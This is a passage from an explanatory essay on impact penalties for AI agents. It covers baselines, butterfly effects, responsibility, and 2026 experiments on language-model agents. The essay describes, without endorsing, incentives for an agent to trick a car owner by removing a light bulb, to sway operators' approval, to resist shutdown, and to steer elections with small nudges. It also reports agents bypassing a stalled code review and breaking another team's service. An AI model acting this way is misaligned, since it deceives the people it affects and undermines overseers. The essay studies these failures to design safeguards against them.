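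Lindner and colleagues made three further objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. For example, if the reward for each cured patient outweighs the penalty for everything the patient then does, it might also outweigh the penalty for treating people who have refused. Second, some tasks have no state that marks them as done. Third, an agent that goes on earning reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. The first and third objections apply even if the designer lists every benefit.

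### Starting the comparison again

Krakovna suggested another fix for cases where such a reward isn't feasible. The agent keeps the initial inaction baseline but resets it to the current state each time it receives a task reward. Krakovna described this as a hybrid of the initial and stepwise versions.

At first this appears to solve both groups of cases. The agent on its way to the shop hasn't received its reward yet, so the penalty still compares the house with one whose door was never opened, and the agent closes the door. Once the painter finishes the car and receives its reward, the baseline includes a pink car and an owner who will soon notice it, so tricking her becomes a deviation.

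Delayed effects can escape the penalty. If the wind rises only after the agent has reached the shop, the baseline already includes the open door when the vase breaks, so the agent is not penalized. Vika's post therefore adds an inaction rollout at each reset, to penalize the agent for delayed effects before the old baseline disappears. But when the painter finishes, the same rollout predicts that the owner will notice the car, and the agent is penalized for that too. The incentive to deceive her then returns earlier in the job, because the agent can avoid the penalty by making sure beforehand that she won't notice. For example, it could remove the bulb from the garage light before it applies the last coat.

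Some cleaning up is possible only after the work is finished. Suppose the painter borrowed a neighbour's ladder and needs it until the painting is done. Once the reward arrives, the missing ladder is part of the new baseline, and the agent has no reason to return it. The penalty at the reset includes the missing ladder, but the rollout simulates the agent doing nothing from then on, so the penalty is the same whether or not the agent plans to return it. The designer could delay the reward until the ladder has been returned, but would have to anticipate the problem first.

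The repair also requires rewards to be rare. If the agent receives a reward at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise baseline again. A designer therefore can't combine resets with the previous repair, which rewards the agent continuously for keeping the task done. Krakovna told AXRP that resets felt "a bit hacky". Resets use the timing of the reward in place of human judgement, treating every effect before it as a means and every effect after it as a benefit.

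Naiff and Goel considered using a limited period instead. The agent chooses a plan for the next $\tau$ steps, and the penalty compares the plan's result with the result of doing nothing for those $\tau$ steps. The agent has a reason to undo effects it caused within this window, so it closes the door, but it has no reason to undo older ones, so it leaves the bridge standing. Lindner and colleagues had similarly argued that a rollout should follow the agent's own policy. In their example, an agent that jumps can't plan its landing if the rollout assumes it does nothing once in the air.

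Naiff and Goel thought that some short-term offsetting might even be desirable, and that the undesirable kind might not be too bad if it was brief. How bad it is depends on how quickly people react. The owner may see her car within minutes, well inside any window long enough for a trip to the shop, so the agent still has a reason to trick her. Wanted effects can be fast or slow, so a time window does not reliably separate them from unwanted ones.

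### A baseline that behaves normally

In a comment on Krakovna's post, Turner suggested a different change, which was to have the stepwise comparison use a simple trained policy instead of doing nothing. This policy would be a "dumber" agent whose behavior shows what should normally happen. It would close a door it had opened and brake at a red light, so leaving the door open or running the light would count as a deviation. It would also let the owner see her car.

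This would pass the tests above, but only because the training includes people's judgements. In the same discussion, a reader asked whether a penalty should rate the baseline as good or bad. Krakovna replied that specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact penalties try to avoid. Turner's version relies on that input. It is also weakest where people have no settled practice to train on, as with a new kind of power plant.

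### Asking people about the largest effects

If allowing good consequences requires human values, Arbital suggests that an impact measure could still help people decide which effects to allow. Before acting, the AGI would list the predicted effects of its plan in order of size. The operators could approve the ones they want, such as patients feeling healthier and a growing population, and the AGI would minimize the rest. Once the operators approve the owner's noticing, the agent gains nothing by tricking her. Lindner and colleagues suggested that a high penalty could prompt the system to ask its designer for feedback, particularly when the penalty conflicts with the task reward.

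This asks less of the measure, which has to find the large effects but doesn't have to know which are good. Naiff and Goel give a reason to think that this is easier. Gandhi and Hitler, they write, would agree that invading Poland has a large impact, though not that it is a good idea. Where two people $A$ and $B$ disagree even about size, a cautious designer can use the higher of their two ratings,

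$$d_{A,B} = \max(d_A, d_B),$$

so that an effect counts as large if it is large to anyone.

A measure of an effect's size must reflect what people consider important, even if they don't agree on what is good. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument of Armstrong's in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. A list of effects ranked by displaced mass would put the planets at the top and the killings far below, where a busy operator might not read. Small effects are also a problem, because news of one broken vase would probably never reach the operators.

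Approval is also a human reaction, and the agent's penalty depends on it. Arbital warns that an AGI may seek out consequences that its programmers would mistakenly approve, or influence them to approve more. If the owner's noticing adds 1 to the penalty and approval removes it, the agent lowers its penalty by getting approval, whether it explains the plan honestly or hides the drawbacks. Arbital says the AGI must somehow have no preference about what the programmers approve, but the impact measure does not itself ensure this.

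## Should an agent be excused for small acts with large consequences?

Armstrong and Levinstein imagined an AI that cooks breakfast on election day for a capricious voter in a very close race. The AI serves him apricots instead of biscuits, partly for that reason he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but they thought it should count as low impact, because an election this close "could be swung by all sorts of minor effects".

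In a butterfly effect, a very small difference in action grows into a large difference in outcome. The name comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's example of a butterfly in Brazil whose wings set off a tornado in Texas. An impact penalty that ignores such effects may let an agent use them to get what it wants, but a penalty that counts them all leaves the agent able to do hardly anything.

### Counting only what the agent can predict

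Armstrong and Levinstein started from the fact that anything an AI does or doesn't do changes where particles end up, and that these differences compound over time. They thought it mattered little if the US president's atoms ended up slightly to the left, but a great deal if the AI eliminated all humans.

The first part is coarse-graining. The designer groups possible worlds into cells, and two worlds share a cell if they agree on every measurement in the list described earlier, such as air pressure in Dhaka and share prices in Shanghai. Worlds in the same cell count as equivalent, even if their atoms are arranged differently. The list must leave out anything tied too closely to the AI. For example, the AI's electricity consumption would always reveal whether it was running, but a whole county's consumption might hide the AI's share in the noise.

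The second part is to compare probabilities instead of outcomes. The penalty $R$, defined earlier, is the largest difference in the probability of any set of readings $V$ between the AI starting ($X$) and failing to start ($\neg X$).

Armstrong and Levinstein described this as asking which changes can be predicted "ex ante", meaning beforehand. Their use of the phrase is unrelated to ex ante offsetting, in which an agent arranges in advance for an effect to be cancelled.

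The comparison of probabilities excuses the cook. Coarse-graining doesn't, because the winner of an election is the kind of fact that belongs on the list. Suppose that $V$ records only the winner, and that without the AI the voter would have eaten biscuits.

| What the AI knows | Chance that Alice wins if the AI cooks apricots | Chance that Alice wins if the AI never starts | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
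| It can't predict how breakfast affects the vote | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| It knows that apricots mean Alice and biscuits mean Bob | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The breakfast, the vote and the winner can be the same in both rows, so that only the AI's knowledge differs. Armstrong and Levinstein counted this as an advantage because it helps separate small, inadvertent effects from larger, deliberate ones.

Their formula therefore doesn't quite match their reason for excusing the breakfast. Minor effects could swing an election that close whether or not the cook understands the voter, so their reason would also excuse a cook that does understand the voter. But the formula gives that cook the largest possible penalty.

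The formula also has a weakness when the list is long. Suppose the list includes the results of ten coin tosses unrelated to the election. Each combination of a winner and ten results now has a probability of at most 1/1,024, so the knowing cook's penalty falls from 1 to 1/1,024. With millions of unpredictable readings, even a catastrophe might add almost nothing to the penalty, unless it made one particular future likely. Adding up the shifts over all combinations and halving the total avoids this, and gives 1 however many coins there are. Armstrong and Levinstein did say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work.

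### Is ignorance a good excuse?

An agent that is penalized only for effects it can predict has a reason not to find out about them. If reading the voter's diary would raise the cook's penalty from 0 to 1, the cook will not read it. That may be harmless in a kitchen, but Arbital raises the question of whether the same rule would let an AI release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would get hurt.

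The answer depends on what the designer measures. Suppose that the poison will kill one of a town's 1,000 residents at random, and that otherwise nobody there would die this week. A penalty based on each resident separately counts only a 0.001 increase in each person's chance of dying. A penalty that includes the number of deaths counts a certain increase from 0 to 1, so the AI gets the full penalty even if it doesn't know who will die.

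In a city, however, the poisoning may be undetectable even in the number of deaths. If about 100 people die there in an ordinary week, with random variation of about ten either way, one more death changes the probability of any particular total by at most about 0.0025. Random variation masks the extra death, just as it masks the AI's electricity consumption in the county's total.

Armstrong and Levinstein's paper contains another penalty that treats ignorance less generously. It asks what an ideal reasoner, with unlimited powers of calculation, could infer from the state of the world at some later date:

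$$R = \mathbb{E}'\left(\left|P(g \mid X, b) - P(g \mid \neg X, b)\right|\right).$$

Here $g$ is an event at the later date, $b$ is background information, $P$ is the ideal reasoner's probability and $\mathbb{E}'$ is the AI's own estimate. The AI takes the size of each possible difference before averaging. If the cook believes that an ideal reasoner could work out the effect of apricots, it gets a penalty of 1, even though it can't tell which candidate the apricots favour. This removes the advantage of not thinking hard, but not the advantage of leaving the diary shut if the diary's contents are not part of $b$.

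### Hurricanes

According to Arbital, a penalty fails if it instead compares how the world actually turns out in the two cases, whether or not the agent could have predicted it. Even twitching a thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on atoms across the galaxy. If impact means the number of things an action affects, every action has the maximum impact, and the penalty no longer influences which action the agent chooses.

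Measuring the size of each change doesn't help in a chaotic system, where tiny differences soon become large ones. Anything the agent does will eventually change the weather. Since the air molecules will move whatever it does, measuring how far they move gives the agent no reason to avoid steering them into a hurricane where it wants one.

Filan turned this into two test cases about a system that cools a data centre. In one, the system can cool the building normally or start an ice age, and both move the air molecules by the same amount. A measure of average conditions in each region would distinguish the two. In the other, almost anything the system does will cause some hurricanes and prevent others, with the total staying about the same. The system can cool the building normally or direct the hurricanes at industrial nations so that those nations stop emitting greenhouse gases.

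An example with invented numbers shows how much the system's measured impact depends on the choice of measure. Suppose ten hurricanes a year each hit a different one of 100 coastal regions. If the system cools the building normally, the hurricanes hit ten random regions, unrelated to the ten they would have hit if it had done nothing.

| What the system does | Regions that fare differently from the baseline, on average | Largest change in any region's chance of being hit | Change in the number of hurricanes |
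|---|---|---|---|
| Cools the building normally | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Directs the hurricanes at ten industrial regions | 18 | 0.9 | 0 |

Two unrelated sets of ten regions have one region in common on average, which leaves nine hit only in the actual world and nine hit only in the baseline, whether or not the system chose its targets. A penalty on actual differences is therefore the same for both plans, and amounts to a fixed penalty for acting at all. If that penalty exceeds the value of the task, the system does nothing. If it is smaller, the system can direct the hurricanes without increasing the penalty. The number of hurricanes doesn't distinguish the two plans either. Only the change in each region's predicted risk does.

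This problem might not appear in training. Arbital notes that a less capable AI may see few causal links between its actions and the rest of the world, and so behave as its designers intended. It might later learn that everything it does affects everything else, and from then on act as if it had no penalty.

An AI that could predict the weather would instead have an incentive to control it. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI uses nanomachines to paint cars and also to build a weather-control system. Painting the cars would disturb the weather anyway, so the system adds little to the penalty for that task. The system then lowers the penalty for later tasks by keeping the weather steady.

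One feature of the weather favours coarse-graining. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) point out in *The Paralysis Argument* that chaotic systems combine small-scale disorder with large-scale order, and can resist small disturbances better than other systems. A butterfly may change a storm's path without changing the number of storms in a typical year. But an election has a single winner, and averaging over many elections doesn't make that result unimportant.

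### Apricots, biscuits and the mega-breakfast

Filan also rewrote the breakfast case to ask what the AI should do if it knows how the voter will react. A fickle voter named Charlie will decide the election. Without the AI, Charlie would eat apricots and vote for Alice. Charlie would prefer biscuits, an ordinary breakfast that any cook might make, but would vote for Bob after eating them.

By Armstrong and Levinstein's reasoning, the AI should serve biscuits. Filan was less sure, because although one close election might not matter much, an AI free to decide many close calls could gradually steer many important features of the world. He noted that impact penalties typically lead the AI to serve apricots, since Alice wins in the baseline.

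Armstrong suggested a stranger version to Filan. The AI can make a normal breakfast or a "mega-breakfast", which only it can make and which is more delicious and nutritious than anything else. Charlie will vote for Norman after the normal breakfast and for Meg after the mega-breakfast. Filan's instinct was that the AI should make the normal breakfast. He thought that if that was right, apricots were probably the right choice in the first case too.

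That inference is open to doubt. Any cook might have served biscuits, so the election was already exposed to that influence, but only the AI could have served a mega-breakfast. A person could consistently allow the biscuits because they are ordinary and forbid the mega-breakfast because it isn't. But Armstrong and Levinstein's stated reason, which is how close the election is, doesn't support this distinction, because the election is equally close in both cases.

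Serving apricots also has a drawback. Charlie doesn't want them, and the AI serves them only because of how Charlie will vote. The penalty was meant to keep the AI out of politics, but it makes the AI choose breakfast for a political reason.

Krakovna told AXRP that both answers were problematic. If the penalty ignores butterfly effects, the agent may have an incentive to use them, but counting them creates other strange incentives. On the whole, she thought agents shouldn't cause even beneficial butterfly effects, because these make an agent's conduct harder to understand. For example, an AI that gave Charlie apricots would have trouble explaining why. She suggested that rewarding agents for acting in ways people can understand might reduce the problem, but she didn't know whether this would work. She also said that nobody had a good definition of which effects are butterfly effects.

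Her suggestion guards better against an AI serving apricots than against one serving biscuits. An AI that wanted Bob to win could serve biscuits and truthfully say that Charlie likes them, which would satisfy anyone who didn't know about the election.

### Ten thousand and one voters

Another invented example shows how the effects of small choices could add up. An AI wants Alice to win an election with 10,001 voters. Each is equally likely to vote for Alice or Bob, and they decide independently. For each voter, the AI can make some trivial choice, such as what to serve for breakfast, that raises the chance of a vote for Alice from 50% to 51%.

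A single nudge changes the result only if the other 10,000 voters are exactly tied, which has a probability of about 0.008. One nudge therefore raises Alice's chance of winning by 0.01 × 0.008, or 0.00008. If the AI nudges everybody, Alice can expect about 5,100.5 votes instead of 5,000.5. The random variation in her total has a standard deviation of about 50 votes, so

$$P(\text{Alice wins}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{5100.5 - 5000.5}{50}\right) = \Phi(2) \approx 0.98.$$

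($\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than $x$ standard deviations above its average.) Each nudge is negligible, but together they raise Alice's chance of winning from 0.5 to about 0.98.

Armstrong and Levinstein's formula handles this case well if $V$ records the winner. It compares everything the AI does with a world in which the AI never starts, so the penalty is about 0.48. The AI doesn't need to predict how any particular person will vote, because predicting a slight tendency is enough. A stepwise penalty also works, because the tiny penalties for each nudge add up to the same 0.48.

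Both penalties work because they count even very small effects. Suppose that Alice's victory is worth 1 to the AI and the penalty has a weight of 2. The first nudge then gains the AI 0.00008 but incurs a penalty of 0.00016, so it isn't worth making. If the designer ignores any effect below 0.001, the AI can make all 10,001 nudges without penalty.

The same happens if 10,001 copies of the AI each nudge one voter. Armstrong and Levinstein's patch for groups of AIs doesn't help, because each copy would calculate its effect as if the others were switched off, and get 0.00008. If it instead assumed the others were nudging too, it would get about 0.00001, because Alice would probably win anyway. Both figures are far below the threshold.

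### Degrees of responsibility

The voters in such an election raise a similar question about how much each contributes to the result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), gave a formal answer. They take the smallest number of other things, $N$, that would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular act. The act's degree of responsibility for the outcome is then

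$$\frac{1}{N+1},$$

or 0 if the act wasn't a cause at all.

If eleven people vote and a candidate wins 6–5, any of the six could have changed the result alone, so $N$ is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one person's vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6. In a vote of 1,001–0, each voter's degree is 1/501.

On this account, a close election makes the cook more responsible. Armstrong and Levinstein excused the breakfast because so many other small things could also have swung the result. But for Chockler and Halpern, an act has less responsibility when other causes would have produced the same result without it, and when Charlie's vote decides the election, no other cause would have. A bus delay could also have changed the result, but that doesn't reduce the breakfast's responsibility, just as each of the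 six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1 even though the other five do too.

These degrees of responsibility would make a poor penalty, however. The six voters' degrees add up to 6, so they don't divide one effect among its causes. Halpern later stressed in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that these degrees do not behave like probabilities. Suppose an AI's penalty equaled the total degree of responsibility of everyone who voted for its candidate. In the election with 10,001 voters, the penalty would be 5,001 for a win by one vote, but only about 2 for a unanimous win. This would encourage the AI to influence more people than it needed to.

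Chockler and Halpern's notion of blame is closer to what a designer needs, because it depends on what the agent believed before acting. Blame is the degree of responsibility that the agent should have expected its act to have. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the rest hold blanks, and no marksman knows which kind he has. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

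For the marksmen, comparing probabilities gives the same answer, because the prisoner's chance of dying falls from 1 to 0.9 if one of them holds his fire. The two methods differ for the cook. Suppose the cook knows that breakfast will decide the election, but thinks apricots are equally likely to favour Alice or Bob. Alice's chance of winning is 0.5 whatever the cook serves, so the two possible effects cancel out and $R$ is 0. They don't cancel out in the degree of blame. Serving apricots has a 0.5 chance of making Alice win, so the cook's degree of blame for her victory is 0.5, and its degree of blame for Bob's is the same.

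Chockler and Halpern also considered a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. If the doctor didn't know about them, the degree of blame is 0. But if they were well documented, a court may consider what the doctor should have known, and then the degree of blame is high. A penalty based on what an agent should have known would remove the advantage of leaving the diary shut. But someone would have to decide how much a careful agent would find out, and we may not want an agent to read people's diaries before it makes breakfast.

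### What it would cost to count everything

MacAskill and Mogensen show how far a strict view of unforeseen effects would reach. When you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay or speed up other people's journeys. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few milliseconds can determine which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. Everything that child does is then partly a result of your drive. Some of the people who exist because of your drive will cause fatal car crashes. Others will prevent crashes, or will exist in place of someone who would have caused one. Over the centuries, your drive may both cause and prevent many deaths.

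Most people who reject consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter) hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that saving one life doesn't make up for taking another. MacAskill and Mogensen test this with an example about enchanted dice. If you roll them you get a dollar, but a low roll saves somebody's life and a high roll kills somebody. Most non-consequentialists would say that you shouldn't roll. But driving to the supermarket is much like rolling the dice, and so is almost everything else you do. It seems to follow that you should do as little as possible for the rest of your life.

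They call this the Paralysis Argument and regard its conclusion as absurd. Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, had similarly argued that even a hermit who did nothing but tend his garden would almost certainly set off disasters over a lifetime, and would prevent about as many.

An impact penalty that counts every difference is stricter still. Suppose a drive will eventually cause 100 deaths and prevent 100 others. For a consequentialist, these cancel out to 0. Someone who gives harms twice the weight of benefits gets −100. The penalty counts all 200 changes against the agent, because a person who lives instead of dying is also a difference from the baseline. Doing nothing adds no penalty by definition, even though people also die in car crashes when the agent does nothing.

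The argument also counts against ignoring effects that leave no trace. Armstrong and Levinstein motivated their second penalty with the example of a person who lived in nineteenth-century London and of whom no record survives. They thought such a person probably had a very low impact. But if that person once held up a carriage, different people may be alive today, even if nobody could ever discover the connection.

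MacAskill and Mogensen consider several ways to avoid the problem, and two of their replies bear directly on penalties. One proposal is that nobody has grounds to complain about the drive, because it is as likely to help any given person as to harm them. This reasoning is close to a penalty calculated separately for each person. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of a town that could buy an ambulance whose on-board AI will run over a pedestrian whenever that saves more patients. Buying it might improve everyone's chance of survival, but it still seems wrong.

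The other option is to ignore harm that passes through somebody else's free choice, as in the case of Charlie's vote. One objection is the case of an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator, who will use them to murder civilians and could easily buy them elsewhere. Intuitively, the trader should refuse. An inaction baseline doesn't capture this, because if the dictator would get the same weapons from another seller, the sale makes almost no difference and the penalty for it is close to zero.

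MacAskill and Mogensen favour a different way to avoid paralysis, which is to devote your life to improving the very long-term future. You could then expect your actions to do more good than harm over time. An AI with an impact penalty can't avoid paralysis this way, because trying to improve the whole future of civilisation would mean having as large an impact as it could. Its designers therefore have to leave some effects out of the penalty.

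### Thresholds

The simplest rule is to ignore effects below a certain probability or size. MacAskill and Mogensen argue against any fixed threshold for probability. With a threshold of 0.001, for example, you could ignore a 0.0009 probability that pressing a button will kill one person. You could also ignore the same probability of killing a million people, although the expected number of deaths would be 900 instead of 0.0009.

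The threshold should therefore depend on how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Setting it would again require human values, since air pressure and elections have no common scale. Such a threshold also doesn't prevent an agent from dividing a large effect into many small ones, as in the election.

A variation is to give less weight to an action's more indirect effects. A reader proposed this in the comments on the blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021). The blog's author replied with another of MacAskill and Mogensen's examples, in which you press a button on a sealed box, setting off millions of hidden mechanisms that eventually kill a person. The causal chain is extremely long, but you have clearly killed someone. An agent whose penalty shrinks with each step would have a reason to build such a box. The discount factor in an inaction rollout has a similar effect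 when each step takes time.

### Cumulative budgets

A designer could instead limit the total of an agent's small effects. If an AI may change Alice's chance of winning by at most 0.1 in total, it would reach that limit after about 1,270 nudges. For this to work with many copies of the AI, they would have to share one limit, and their operators would need a way to keep a common record.

The designer also has to decide whether effects in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a cook with no interest in politics serves 10,001 breakfasts, each of which randomly moves Alice's chance up or down by 0.00008. If the budget adds up the sizes of these effects, the total is 0.8. The harmless cook would exceed the limit, and any agent that worked for long enough would eventually be unable to act. If opposite effects cancel, the cook's total will typically be about 0.008, while the total for the AI that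 nudges everyone towards Alice will still be 0.48.

A limit on the net effect therefore separates steering from accident quite well without examining the agent's reasons. But it also lets the agent recover part of its budget by offsetting earlier effects. After helping Alice, the agent could nudge other voters towards Bob, whether or not anyone wanted that. The limit works only for outcomes that the designer thought to track. It also doesn't settle the original case, where a single breakfast for a voter the AI understands would use up the whole budget.

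### Intention

The remaining option is to hold the agent responsible for a butterfly effect only if it acted to bring the effect about. This would excuse the cook who serves biscuits because Charlie likes them, but penalise the cook who serves them to elect Bob. It would also penalise the AI that serves apricots to keep the election on its baseline course. A designer could test for such a motive by asking whether the AI would make the same breakfast if Charlie's vote didn't depend on it. The path-specific objectives described earlier build a similar test into the agent's calculation.

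*The Paralysis of Deontology?* gives the same reply to MacAskill and Mogensen, and credits it to David O'Brien. The traditional doctrine of double effect treats harm that a person intends, or uses as a means, as worse than harm the person merely foresees. If the special rule against doing harm covers only the first kind, a trip to the supermarket doesn't break it, because the driver doesn't intend anyone to die in a future car crash. Foreseen harm would still count, but only as something to weigh against the expected benefits.

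The post also points out a problem with excusing unintended harm. Most people think it wrong to drive over one person on the way to rescuing five, even though the driver doesn't intend the death. Nye gives a harder case, in which you can save five patients either by taking one healthy person's organs or by fetching drugs along a road where you will run over four people. Under a rule that forbids only intended harm, you should run over the four. An agent penalized only for intended effects would likewise prefer a plan with four foreseen but unintended disasters to a plan with one intended disaster.

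This may matter least for butterfly effects, because an agent usually can't foresee them in any detail. A designer could apply the test of intention only to them and keep an ordinary penalty for effects the agent can predict. But the exemption would then cover fewer effects as the agent became more capable. An agent that understands Charlie can predict the election, so the breakfast is no longer exempt.

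A test of intention can also miss a steady bias. Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender shifted its users' tastes although its objective gave it no incentive to. An AI cook could similarly favour one candidate by a percentage point in every kitchen because of habits it picked up in training. A limit on net effects would catch this bias if someone were tracking the election.

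## Are such penalties used on today's AI agents?

The experiments described so far used gridworlds, small hand-written problems or simulated users. Today's AI agents are mostly language models that browse the web, write code and send messages, so their work reaches people who can react to it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, publish documents that guide their models' behavior with written principles, not an impact penalty. Companies don't publish every detail of their training, so some may use a penalty privately. Two research groups tested penalties on language-model agents in 2026, but neither reports training a model with one.

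### Living cells

Before that, the largest test of an impact penalty was probably in SafeLife, which is based on Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells that come to life or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. In SafeLife, an agent moves around the grid to do a task. Cells in the eight squares around the agent cannot come to life or die, so it can disturb a pattern just by walking past.

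Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), compares SafeLife with the earlier gridworlds, which had a handful of fixed layouts, each with one possible, immediate side effect. SafeLife generates its worlds at random and offers many chances to do damage, which then spreads chaotically. This makes it a better test of butterfly effects.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. The agents completed their tasks and avoided many side effects, although the penalty protected their ability to pursue only one auxiliary goal, which the researchers had generated at random. Turner's group had needed about five such goals in the gridworlds. The SafeLife result is some of the best evidence that a penalty can protect things the designer never listed.

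But SafeLife has nobody who could choose how to react to the agent. Its cells respond to the agent's presence by following fixed rules. *SafeLife 1.0* mentions play with several agents only as a future step. An agent could therefore do well in SafeLife and still deceive people or lock them out of a room.

### Adventure games with overseers

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies a descendant of the same measure to language models. Its main test with a sequence of connected choices uses MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which people have labelled unethical actions such as stealing and betrayal. At each step, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rates how useful each available action would be. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also rate every action, and each copy considers a single ethical concern, such as honesty or fairness. The penalty for action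 $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,\right|,$$

where $q_i$ is the rating from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ is the baseline action. The system takes the action with the highest usefulness after subtracting $\lambda\Delta$. The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline is the available action with the fewest ethical violations, as counted by another call to Sonnet 4.5.

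The system also adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it plays:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the number of avoidable violations at step $t$, $\alpha$ is the rate the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$, set to 0.1 in this test, controls how fast $\lambda$ adjusts. With $\alpha$ at 15%, one violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.085 and a step without violations lowers it by 0.015, so about six steps without violations cancel one violation. Adjusting $\lambda$ this way addresses Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about finding a workable weight, as long as the designer can observe violations and survive them. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one of the games.

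| Setting | Violation rate | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Penalty, target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Penalty, target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Penalty, target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two fifths with no clear loss of reward, since a difference of 1.5 is well within the variation between runs. The strictest target reduced the reward by about a quarter. In a second test, weaker models reviewed code from a stronger model that was sometimes told to sabotage it, and the share of sabotaged code that got through stayed close to the chosen targets.

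Unlike the penalties in earlier sections, this one is computed without forecasting what people would do if the agent did nothing. A character's reaction affects the penalty only if an overseer accounts for it when rating the action. The overseers' ratings also bring in human values, which Turner had hoped to leave out of the measure. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it penalizes an action rated more honest than the baseline as much as one rated less honest by the same amount.

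### A penalty for breaking other people's software

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a more direct penalty. Two agents, both running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, work in a shared codebase, and one needs a change to a file that the other owns. A reviewer is supposed to approve such changes but has stopped responding, so the owner can only help by bypassing the review and making the change itself. The obvious change breaks a service that belongs to an absent team, but a more careful change would not.

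A favour counts as harmful if the absent team's tests fail and undoing the favour makes them pass again. The baseline is therefore the same code without the favour. The researchers deducted points for harmful favours and repeatedly told the agents about the harm. They ran 20 sequences of 10 tasks with the penalty and 20 without it.

Without the penalty, the owner did the favour in 77.5% of tasks, and 43.9% of those favours were harmful. With the penalty, it did the favour in 70.5% of tasks, and 24.1% of those were harmful. The number of harmful favours fell from 68 to 34 in 200 tasks. If the agents had only done fewer favours, without taking more care, about 62 would still have been harmful, so most of the improvement came from safer changes. For example, one owner raised a limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service when there was no penalty, but with the penalty it added a separate setting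 for the one service that needed it. Another owner did a harmless favour without the penalty and did nothing when the penalty was applied.

The deduction may have made little difference. In a separate condition, the researchers deducted nothing but told the agents exactly which change had caused each failure. Harmful favours fell to 36, about as few as with the penalty, while the owner helped in 87% of tasks. Choudhury and colleagues did not test a deduction without this feedback, so their results don't show that the deduction adds anything to the feedback.

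The penalty also covers one specified kind of harm rather than change in general, and the designers must be able to detect that harm. The absent team takes no actions in the experiment, such as complaining, repairing the service or asking who broke it, so there are no human reactions for the agents to respond to or for the penalty to account for.

### Written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a rule called "Control and communicate side effects". Under this rule, the assistant should "minimize side effects — especially irreversible ones" and keep each action in proportion to its objective. The rule combines two ideas that researchers on impact penalties tried to keep separate: limiting external effects of any kind, and avoiding "bad surprises", which are lasting negative results that the user might not have intended. The second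 idea depends on what people want, so it lets the assistant leave wanted effects in place, such as a user noticing that the car she asked to be pink is pink.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails. The assistant should offer to archive them instead, so that she can get them back if it makes a mistake. Before taking a step that can't be reversed, the assistant should prepare in case it fails or gets shut down halfway, for instance by making a backup. People would likewise want the system building a nuclear plant to put in the safety features before the reactor.

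A companion rule requires the user and the assistant to agree on which goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. This agreement partly serves as a baseline, because the assistant can compare its plan with what the user agreed to instead of imagining a world in which it never acted.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". It is hard to tell how well they do this. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reported that its later GPT-5 models had Model Spec compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 per cent range, but those tests covered only text conversations, and the company planned to add tests of agents.

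Developers can also restrict an agent's tools from outside the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes several ways to do this. One system gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and another blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets tool providers label their tools as read-only or destructive, but these labels are only advisory. Such controls work best when the operation itself is dangerous. They work less well when the harm comes through a person's response, as when an email persuades someone to delete files.

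### Who answers for other people's choices?

OpenAI's rules hold the assistant responsible for what it gets others to do on its behalf. They list delegating to a sub-agent as a side effect and forbid creating sub-agents without authorisation. If the assistant delegates, it must make sure that sub-agents and third parties keep to the agreed limits. This covers Armstrong's sub-agent loophole. The rules don't specify how to treat a person who merely reacts to the assistant's work. But they define a bad surprise by its result, regardless of who acted last, which suggests that human-mediated effects count.

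Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, comes closer to the opposite view. Its chapter *Avoiding harm* treats direct harms as generally worse than facilitated harms that happen "via the free actions of a third party". It also generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what someone asked it to do.

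This reduces responsibility but doesn't remove it, so it lies between the ends of Turner's continuum. The word "free" also recalls Hart and Honoré's principle about free and informed acts.

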